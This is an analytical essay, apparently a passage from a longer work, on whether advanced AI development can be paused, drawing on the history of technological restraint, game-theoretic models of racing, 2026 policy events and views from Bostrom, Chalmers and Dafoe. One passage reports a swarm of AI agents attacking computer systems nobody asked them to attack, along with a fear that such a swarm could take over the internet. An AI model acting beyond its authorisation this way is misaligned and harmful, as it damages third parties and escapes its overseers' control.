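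The Soviet programme is the worst case for anyone who hopes that a ban would hold. The treaty covered a weapon that most people found repulsive, and the United States had already given up its own programme, yet the Soviet Union cheated for almost twenty years. Kurzweil warns that research would continue in secret after a ban, and here a government funded, housed and protected it. AI Impacts names the programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what nearly everyone considers unethical.

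The cheating was easier because the treaty provided for no routine inspections and because a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. Inspectors of AI training sites would face a similar problem.

The Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from cheating on the biological weapons treaty, partly because its weapons were hard to control and dangerous to the side that used them. A government that secretly built advanced machine intelligence might gain far more. If so, a ban on AI would need a way to detect violations much sooner than the treaty did.

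### Missing cases and easy cases

Neither side's collection is a fair sample. Potter began with a list of historic inventions, which couldn't include a technology that everyone had declined to develop, however tempting it was. Even if each invention on the list had several independent inventors, that wouldn't show how many other technologies people had successfully prevented.

Abandoned projects also tend to leave fewer traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give up a fraction *f* of the technologies that tempt them, and that historians notice every technology people built but only a fraction *r* of those they gave up. The share of restraint among the cases that historians notice is then

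*fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*)

If people give up one tempting technology in five, and historians notice a tenth of those but all of the others, restraint makes up only 2.4 percent of the cases historians notice. Verfassungsblog adds that people often misread the cases of restraint they do notice. When a government abandons a weapon because of its risks, later observers may assume that the weapon could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

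Lists of technological restraint have the opposite bias, because they can include things people hardly wanted, which take little willpower to give up. In the 1950s the American physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. That is weak evidence of restraint, since an army could probably have done little with such a bomb that it couldn't do with several smaller ones. The same is partly true of cloning and Concorde. A list that counts every unused idea can grow very long without including any technology that resembles AI.

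Most cases in the collections concern one country, one profession or a few companies. A prohibition on nuclear power in Italy, for example, can work if Italy alone keeps it. Preventing advanced machine intelligence permanently would require every capable developer in the world to hold back.

### How close AI comes to these cases

The record refutes the idea that people build whatever they can. It also weakens Moravec's claim that whoever holds back soon loses, since Germany, the cautious biologists and the countries that gave up nuclear weapons programmes have all survived. But the technologies they gave up were usually less valuable, slower to produce benefits or easier to replace than advanced AI would be. AI companies earn money from each improvement long before they reach human-level systems, and armies can use the same improvements.

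Verfassungsblog lists features that helped people give up earlier technologies. Some projects needed years of work before they produced anything useful, some depended on a single institution that could cancel them, and some aroused strong public disgust. AI has these features weakly or not at all. Mirror bacteria have more of them, so scientists' restraint over mirror bacteria is poor evidence that AI companies would behave the same way.

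Incentives can change, though. After Chernobyl, Italian voters wanted reactors much less, although the physics was the same. AI Impacts finds that opponents of nuclear power and of deliberately infecting volunteers still cite disasters from decades ago. A serious AI accident might turn voters and investors against AI in the same way, and a company expects less profit if it believes its product could destroy the company. But an AI accident might be too small to change anyone's mind or too large to recover from.

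Very few past cases combine a strong military incentive with an attempt at worldwide restraint. The clearest are the 1946 plan to put nuclear weapons work under international control, which governments never adopted, and the 1972 treaty that the Soviet Union broke. Two failures are a bad sign, but they are also a tiny sample. A standard rule for such situations, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds as

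(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

With no successes in two attempts, the rule gives a third attempt a one in four chance of success. This isn't a forecast for AI, because the rule treats the attempts as alike and they plainly aren't. But it does show that two failures fall far short of proving that a third attempt would be hopeless.

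## Whether rival developers and governments can agree to stop

The Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after the United States had stopped, and anyone who proposes a halt to advanced AI has to explain why rivals wouldn't keep building it after others stopped. A developer that would stop if the others did may still race because it expects them to. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, gives a simple way to tell when this happens.

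### Two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pause or to race to build advanced machine intelligence, and neither sees the other's choice in time to respond. If both pause, they have time to make their systems safe, and each scores 3. If both race, they skimp on safety, and each scores 1. A developer that pauses alone scores 0, because its rival builds the machines and takes the market. People disagree about the score for racing alone.

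| Developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Suppose a developer scores 4 if it races while its rival pauses, 3 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while its rival races. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Moravec's argument from competition has roughly this form.

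Racing alone may pay only 2, because the winner also bears the danger of what it has built. Racing is then still the better answer to a rival that races, but pausing is the better answer to a rival that pauses. This is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. If *p* is the probability that the rival pauses, the average scores are

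pausing = 3*p*

racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

and pausing is better when *p* is above one half.

A developer who thinks advanced machine intelligence is inevitable expects others to build it regardless, and so assigns a low value to *p*, the probability that the other developer pauses. If *p* is 0.3, pausing scores 0.9 on average and racing scores 1.3, so the developer races. If *p* is 0.7, pausing scores 2.1 and racing scores 1.7, so the developer pauses. Two developers who both believe in inevitability will therefore both race, and each will see the other racing and conclude that the belief was correct. They would both have paused, with the same technology and the same fears, if each had expected the other to.

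So the belief can decide the result in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing has the higher payoff at every value of *p*. Anyone who wants a pause there has to change the payoffs.

In a stag hunt, coordinating a pause gets harder as the number of developers grows. If pausing scores 3 when everyone pauses and 0 otherwise, a developer has reason to pause only if it thinks it more likely than not that all the others will. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be at least 87 percent likely to pause.

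### Which game AI resembles

If racing alone pays *T*, pausing is better when

*p* > 1 / (4 − *T*)

as long as *T* is below 3. At 2.5, a developer needs to be two-thirds sure of its rival. At 3 or more, no degree of trust short of certainty is enough. Much therefore depends on how far the winner could control and profit from the machine.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead would be worth as much as is usually claimed. He asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. A government convinced by this would lower its estimate of *T*, and might find that it was in a stag hunt.

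Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody, whoever builds it, should conclude that a developer never loses anything by pausing, because it ends up no worse off than one that races.

Rivals may also disagree about the danger. Suppose a worried developer values racing alone at 2 and a confident one values it at 4. The confident developer races whatever happens. The worried one can work this out, so its *p* falls to zero and it races too. A single capable developer who dismisses the danger can therefore keep all the others racing, even if they would rather stop.

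### Inspection, penalties and chips

Penalties can make pausing the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose inspectors catch a developer that races with probability *d* and impose a fine *F*, measured in the same units as the scores. With *T* at 4, a developer gains exactly 1 by racing whatever its rival does, so pausing becomes better in both cases when

*dF* > 1

If inspectors catch one violator in five, the fine has to exceed 5, which is more than anyone can win by racing. If they catch nine in ten, a fine of 1.2 is enough. A government can fine a company that much, but nobody can fine a great power. Other countries can respond by refusing to sell it chips or by resuming their own work.

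Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. Suppose the scores are monthly and the pause is meant to last ten months. If both developers keep to it, each scores 30. A developer that races in secret for *k* months, until its rival finds out and races too, scores 4*k* + (10 − *k*). That is 28 if the rival takes six months to find out and 31 if it takes seven. This assumes that the rival can still catch up. A developer whose AI was rapidly improving itself might need only one undetected month to get too far ahead.

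Inspectors would have more to look at with AI than they did with biological weapons. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The largest data centres draw as much power as a city. A few governments could count the chips as they leave the factory and check where they go.

This would work best for large training runs. Counting chips doesn't show whether a company is using a trained model to answer customers' questions or to help design the model's successor. Somebody has to check that from inside the company.

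### The race for the atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and the United States soon feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In 1942 the German army concluded that nobody could build one in time to affect the war. Its scientists carried on with a small reactor project, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In the same year the American government set up the Manhattan Project, which came to employ more than 100,000 people, although Germany was no longer making a serious attempt to build a bomb.

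Each side was mistaken about the other. The Americans thought Germany might be ahead, while the German physicists thought nobody else could have succeeded where they had failed. The British were holding ten of these physicists in a country house when they told them about Hiroshima, and some at first refused to believe it.

The American mistake lasted until late 1944, when an intelligence mission following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

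So a false belief about a rival started the project and kept it urgent, but correcting the belief didn't stop it. By then the American government had other reasons to finish, including the war with Japan, rivalry with the Soviet Union and the momentum that Joy described. In the game, racing alone still had a payoff of 4. If AI follows the same pattern, accurate information about rivals will help most when it comes early, before developers have other reasons to continue.

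### The call for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

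On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei feared that a similar one could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

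He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as some bank regulators work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

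Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the pause others demanded in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

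Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, endorsed the idea the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Parekh (2026) adds Microsoft's chief executive to the supporters and counts as a dissenter Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which earns its money by selling chips to the competing AI developers.

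Such endorsements are weak evidence about which game the companies are in, because a developer would endorse the essay in either one. In a stag hunt, it wants its rivals to pause so that it can pause too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it wants them to pause so that it can continue alone.

### Washington, the courts and Beijing

President Trump had rejected calls for more oversight of AI, and on 29 September he offered the companies a voluntary pact instead. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser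 David Sacks treated the accord as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called it only "a start".

In the accord, six important developers and suppliers endorse the principle of outside checks, and the wording leaves room for later laws. But the accord sets no limit on the pace of development, and the companies face no penalty for breaking it, so *F* in the formula above is close to zero.

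A limit that the companies set themselves might also be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, since customers then get less for their money. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

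To win, the subscribers would have to show that the executives had agreed on something, and many critics of the slowdown complain that they hadn't. Even so, the threat of damages makes a joint pause less attractive to companies that want one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest other ways to organise safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could still slow the companies itself, because antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to restrain one another but not to obey a statute.

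Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed such a statute on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says that nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and that work on other advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency had written rules for it. A company that broke the ban could be dissolved, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI.

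The bill includes the heavy penalty that the accord lacks. It would make the United States pause before other countries agreed to, although it would commit the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI who said "we shouldn't be playing such games".

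In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had decided few contests but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and many Democrats may prefer something milder than a ban.

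Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, reports that Beijing first responded by denouncing the September essay as fearmongering and as a "Cold War playbook" presented as safety. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei wants Beijing to co-operate on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's supply of advanced chips, and he wants the pause to preserve the American lead. The Chinese government could see this as a request to remain behind.

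Export controls make it safer for American developers to pause, because China would catch up more slowly. But they may also convince the Chinese government that the Americans are trying to win and are therefore less likely to pause. In September the American and Chinese governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help each government learn about dangers the other has seen, though it doesn't limit anyone's research. A government that thinks AI is more dangerous has less reason to race.

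### What had changed by December

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. Some of the proposals needed only one company to act, while others needed one or more governments.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Anthropic had begun; the accord encourages others |
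| A wait before a new model helps to build its successors | Anthropic adopted 14 days; Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 |
| More time for safety before the next model | Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January |
| Common limits for companies in democratic countries | None |
| Agreement between the United States and China | A hotline for incidents |
| A legal ban on superintelligence | Introduced in Congress but not passed |

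The delay set Anthropic back. In an essay quoted in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay allowed the company to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. No accident had forced the decision, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

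Six weeks looks shorter given how fast the technology is advancing. METR reported on 20 November that the length of tasks AI can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks and 9 percent in 14 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated how much time the waiting period might gain. He supposed that six more generations of models would lead to an AI that nobody could stop. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he had asked for in September. The 14-day wait therefore falls far short of Amodei's own goal. Häggström thinks that a company which may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors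 do.

The industry as a whole did not visibly slow down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, though The Straits Times reports that the company also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks on 18 November, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Companies had probably done much of the work on these models before Amodei's first essay, so the releases are weak evidence of whether anyone slowed down afterwards. If a company moved a training run from November to January, the effect would show up in 2027.

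### Going first

Häggström's demand revived the question of whether a company should stop alone. Anthropic had earlier said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion it wanted, a remark that Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes from press reports. The blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, adds that leading companies can afford expensive precautions only because they are ahead. If they paused, the followers would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, the company whose founders think full automation inevitable, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

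The objection is strongest when rivals choose without seeing what the others do. A public pause changes this, because a rival can see it and respond. In a stag hunt, the rival scores 3 by joining the pause and 2 by racing alone, so it joins, and the developer that paused first can expect to score 3. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival scores 3 by joining and 4 by racing, so it races, and the first developer scores 0.

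A developer who doesn't know which game it is in can limit its losses by making the pause conditional. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company announce that it has stopped improving its models' capabilities, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume if nobody follows. Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that one company can define such a pause more easily than several can negotiate one, since it knows how its own teams work. If the pause failed, the company would have lost some months but kept its staff. He admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

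Anthropic is trying something similar on a very small scale by waiting 14 days, but its rivals have less reason to respond to two weeks than to a real halt. The company also remains near the front of the race. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay in front leads others to race too. Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a related complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* about plans for the more careful companies to get ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. He argues that in practice this amounts to openly racing to dominate, since both groups accelerate because they consider themselves the good side.

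### Who controls the pace

People who think the pace of AI is a choice can point to several decisions in 2026. Amodei postponed a training run that Anthropic was able to start. In June, according to Parekh, the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. This shows that officials can act quickly when they want to. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what companies find profitable. For the same reason, he doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, and he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it.

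Amodei's language has also shifted. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him saying that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". By November he was writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices" of developers and societies. The two statements are compatible, since he meant that advanced machine intelligence is coming and that people can influence how dangerous it is. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

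The same months can also be read the opposite way, as showing how little control any of these people have. The head of Anthropic, a leading company, said that the industry was moving dangerously fast. His main competitors agreed, and all of them kept releasing models. He proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but adopted only 14 at Anthropic. The company was selling shares to the public that autumn, and Basu reports that it warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. If someone in that position can delay by only a few weeks, Moravec's image of mosquitoes pushing at a boulder seems fair.

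Goertzel offers a psychological explanation for the gap between words and actions. He has worked on AGI for decades and rejects the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. He argues that people evolved both selfish and group-minded motives, and that they hide the conflict from themselves with stories in which the two agree. On this view, Amodei can be sincerely worried and still favour a plan that suits Anthropic. Goertzel finds the worry "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism about who should control the technology. He thinks competition for limited resources can make any company or country grandiose, including his own projects, so he has little faith in getting AGI into the right hands.

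A plan can work even if its supporters have mixed motives, as governments have signed useful treaties for selfish reasons. But Goertzel's suspicion is a good reason to judge developers more by what they give up than by what they say. By that measure, Anthropic showed a little restraint, and few of the other companies that welcomed the September essay had publicly given up anything comparable by early December.

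The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about single companies and the other is about all of them together. Amodei could delay his own training run by six weeks, but he couldn't delay Google's. A government could delay both, but the American government chose a voluntary accord. That choice makes a slowdown less likely, but it is poor evidence that a binding limit with inspectors and penalties would have failed, because nobody has tried one. In January Anthropic has to decide whether to begin training its next model, and the new Congress has to decide whether to take up the bills.

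## How AI safety researchers have judged the two positions

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and people who study the dangers of advanced AI have argued about both claims for some twenty years. Many early members of their field, AI safety, had read Vinge and Kurzweil and took it for granted that the singularity would come. Around 2010 two philosophers added a condition, that the machines will come if nobody stops developing them, and researchers have disagreed since about how real the possibility of stopping is.

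### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed what he called the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could give them. A possible technology is one that physical laws and the available materials allow. The conjecture concerns what people will be able to do, and leaves open which inventions will let them do it and when.

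Bostrom's reason is that as long as research in general continues, people eventually get the capabilities they neglected. A government can get one capability sooner by funding it ahead of another, but the other still follows, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and theories have made the direct route almost effortless. For example, the number of chips needed to train a given AI system falls as chips and methods improve.

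If people gave up scientific and technological development altogether, the condition would fail, and the conjecture would imply nothing about AI. If they gave up only AI and went on improving chips, medicine and brain science, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture would imply that they would eventually develop advanced AI. A permanent ban on AI alone would therefore be a counterexample to the conjecture. Bostrom allows for this possibility, noting that the conjecture would be false if people never developed some important technology that was within their power. The word "effectively" in the condition means that a halt can count even if a few people carry on in secret, though the summary in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* omits the word.

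Bostrom doubted that people would stop. In the same paper, he asks why technology might level off for good, and raises four problems with the answer that humanity will decide to give it up. Enough people would have to want this, and their decision would have to bind every country and underground movement and last for tens of thousands of years. They would also have to manage this without mind control or total surveillance, which might change human life as much as the technology they were trying to avoid.

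These are serious problems, but a ban has to be permanent only because of the question Bostrom was asking. If a ban had a 99 percent chance of surviving each century (an invented figure), it would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years. But a government that wanted a hundred years to study the machines before anyone built them could still be 99 percent sure that the ban would last long enough.

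Bostrom set no date and was unconvinced by Kurzweil's. He suggested that Kurzweil had picked fast-moving technologies, and that economic growth would be a fairer measure of progress because it weights each invention by its economic importance. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, which makes it 32 times larger after a century. Kurzweil's overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, which would make it 1,024 times higher after a century. Bostrom also cited the historian Vaclav Smil, who considers the 1880s the most innovative decade in history. If Smil is right, the acceleration that Kurzweil relies on isn't visible in technology as a whole.

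### Chalmers and the "absent defeaters" clause

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, laid out the argument for superintelligence in numbered steps, so that opponents could see exactly which one they had to deny. He writes AI for a machine at the human level, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline:

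1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers cautiously defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware, such as Moravec's, because he thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms and that nobody was close to doing so. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. The progress of 2025 and 2026 makes that timeline look too slow.

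One of his arguments for the first step resembles Moravec's. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The third step rests on the assumption that an increase in a machine's intelligence brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design machines, which may be false. If a gain of 10 percent in one generation allows a gain of only 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent and so on, the machines never exceed their starting point by more than about 21 percent, and no explosion occurs.

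Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could be a defeater, and so could a ban on the research if people widely judged superintelligence to be a bad idea.

Chalmers leaves technical failure out of his definition of "defeater". If nobody can work out how to build AI, or if cleverer machines are no better at design, then the capacity never existed and one of his premises is false. If "defeater" meant anything that stops superintelligence, the argument would be empty, because its conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

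Because the clause is attached to every step, people can stop before AI, after AI or after AI+. They may not have long to stop after AI+. Chalmers thinks "within years" would also be a reasonable estimate for the later steps, and he mentions that some people expect the final one to take days. By then the decision may not be entirely human. Chalmers allows that "our successors" could also decide to prevent a singularity, and a machine might do so by declining to build its own replacement.

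Chalmers says that considerations internal to AI can't rule out a decision to stop, so he estimates how likely superintelligence is if nobody prevents it. He adds that people might argue on other grounds about how likely such a decision is. Those arguments have to draw on history and politics.

### Dafoe on when competition decides

Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism carefully distinguishes the claims that people group under that name. He thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, under different conditions. His interview with 80,000 Hours covers the main claims.

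One account of technological change is that people build their political aims into physical things. Paris, for example, got long, straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Another is momentum, the tendency of a large system to keep going because people have already sunk so much money into it. Langdon Winner described a third possibility, in which societies drift on a "sea of unintended consequences" without choosing their future. None of these accounts supports the claim that a technology is inevitable. Someone chose to build the boulevards, momentum makes late changes expensive but leaves early ones possible, and a drifting society doesn't follow a fixed path.

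Dafoe is close to Moravec on the remaining claim, that competition selects among whole ways of life. Two friends can build whatever they like in a garage, but spreading their invention takes resources, so they have to survive economic competition. A society also has to survive its neighbours' armies and, in the long run, its own environment. When one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others eventually have to copy it or lose their resources to that group. Farming may be the clearest case, since it spread even though it probably made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years.

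Selection can work without constant war because governments imagine the wars they might lose and buy weapons to avoid losing them, much as aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels to avoid learning from crashes. Dafoe thinks this is partly why close studies of particular inventions miss the pressure. A historian who reads the minutes of a meeting finds people talking about national greatness when there is no apparent enemy.

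Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who took power at the start of the 17th century, gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns until, in his telling, the country forgot how. Historians dispute how far this went, since farmers and local lords kept many firearms. Japan lived more or less as its rulers wished for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships to demand trade. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again the next year, he said he would bring more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West.

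Japan's case supports Moravec's view that a society can't refuse a powerful technology forever while others develop it. But Moravec said such a society would soon fall, and Japan held out for two hundred years. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, attributed this to the sea, which made Japan hard to invade. A country that gave up advanced AI today would have less protection, because rivals can send software and drones across an ocean immediately.

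Dafoe therefore accepts Moravec's mechanism, but only under certain conditions. Competition determines the outcome over long periods and for large groups, when rivals are near enough to be a threat and the technology gives its users a real advantage. Over shorter periods, or where rivals are less of a threat, people have more choice. He adds that military competition has declined in the modern era and that the world now shares more of a common culture, both of which could weaken the competitive pressure. Like Moravec, though, he leaves open what happens if every group holds back.

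### Regulation without relinquishment

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed the field's proposals for dealing with advanced machine intelligence. One of the oldest is to give up the technology. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler urged people to destroy every machine before machines became their masters.

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment but generally supported regulation. They expected regulation to be very difficult, but countries had managed to regulate many technologies internationally, and an AGI arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. They thought relinquishment had the same difficulties to a greater degree. They knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general technology with many uses, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect relinquishment to work in the future.

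Their observation about history is fair but weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly anyone has seriously tried to give up such a technology worldwide. They also asked for relinquishment "for good", which is much harder than a delay. Their two categories are also hard to separate. A rule that developers must get a licence before training a very large model is regulation, but it becomes relinquishment if the regulator turns down every application. The Sanders and Casar bill mixes the two, with a ban and a temporary pause.

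### Preparing for the machines

Researchers who think nobody will stop advanced machine intelligence can still try to change which technologies arrive before it. Bostrom wrote that the consequences of new capabilities may depend on the order in which people obtain them. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which engineers could have invented without cars and had ready when cars became common, instead of decades later. He says the whole field of AGI safety is an attempt to change the order in this way.

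He also explains why such attempts often fail. The planner has to spot two lines of research that would both work, which is hard, because anyone who can reliably spot even one could start a very profitable company. The planner must also foresee where each line leads, including the later inventions it makes possible. This objection applies only partly to AI safety research, because we don't need to predict much about the coming decades to think that a method for controlling powerful machines should exist before the machines do.

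Others conclude that they should build the machines themselves. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later, in a lawsuit between the two men.

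### Testing "someone else will build it"

Altman's reasoning can be sound, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to enter the race. Let *w* be the chance that by entering it finishes first in place of a less careful rival, and *D* the difference between the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe and its own. Let *y* be the number of years by which its entry brings the machines forward, and *s* the amount by which each extra year of preparation would reduce the risk. Entering then makes the world safer if

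*wD* > *ys*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laboratory has a 25 percent chance of displacing its rival, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent with the rival's machine and 10 percent with the laboratory's. Entering the race would therefore lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If a year of preparation would lower it by 3 points, the laboratory does more harm than good once it speeds up the race by more than ten months.

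The argument works only if the rival is about as fast as the laboratory and less careful. If the rival would have needed another ten years, *y* is close to ten, and the laboratory has brought the danger forward by almost that long. *D* is zero if the rival is just as careful, or if the machine would kill everyone whoever built it, so the argument fails for people who trust their rivals to be careful and for people who think no amount of care would be enough.

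*D* may also shrink once the race begins. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely. Letting the teams know how far along the others are can also raise the risk, because teams that know they are close together take more chances. A laboratory that enters the race because it is careful may therefore become less careful, and make its rivals less careful too.

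The record so far gives some reason to doubt the argument. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. In 2021 several of OpenAI's senior staff, including Amodei, left to found Anthropic, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried out its own chatbot and merged its two AI laboratories. There were soon three leading developers instead of one, each with leaders who had warned about the danger. Nobody knows how large *y* was, though. Barnett and colleagues estimate that there was enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 by about 2020, which suggests that somebody else might have built one before long.

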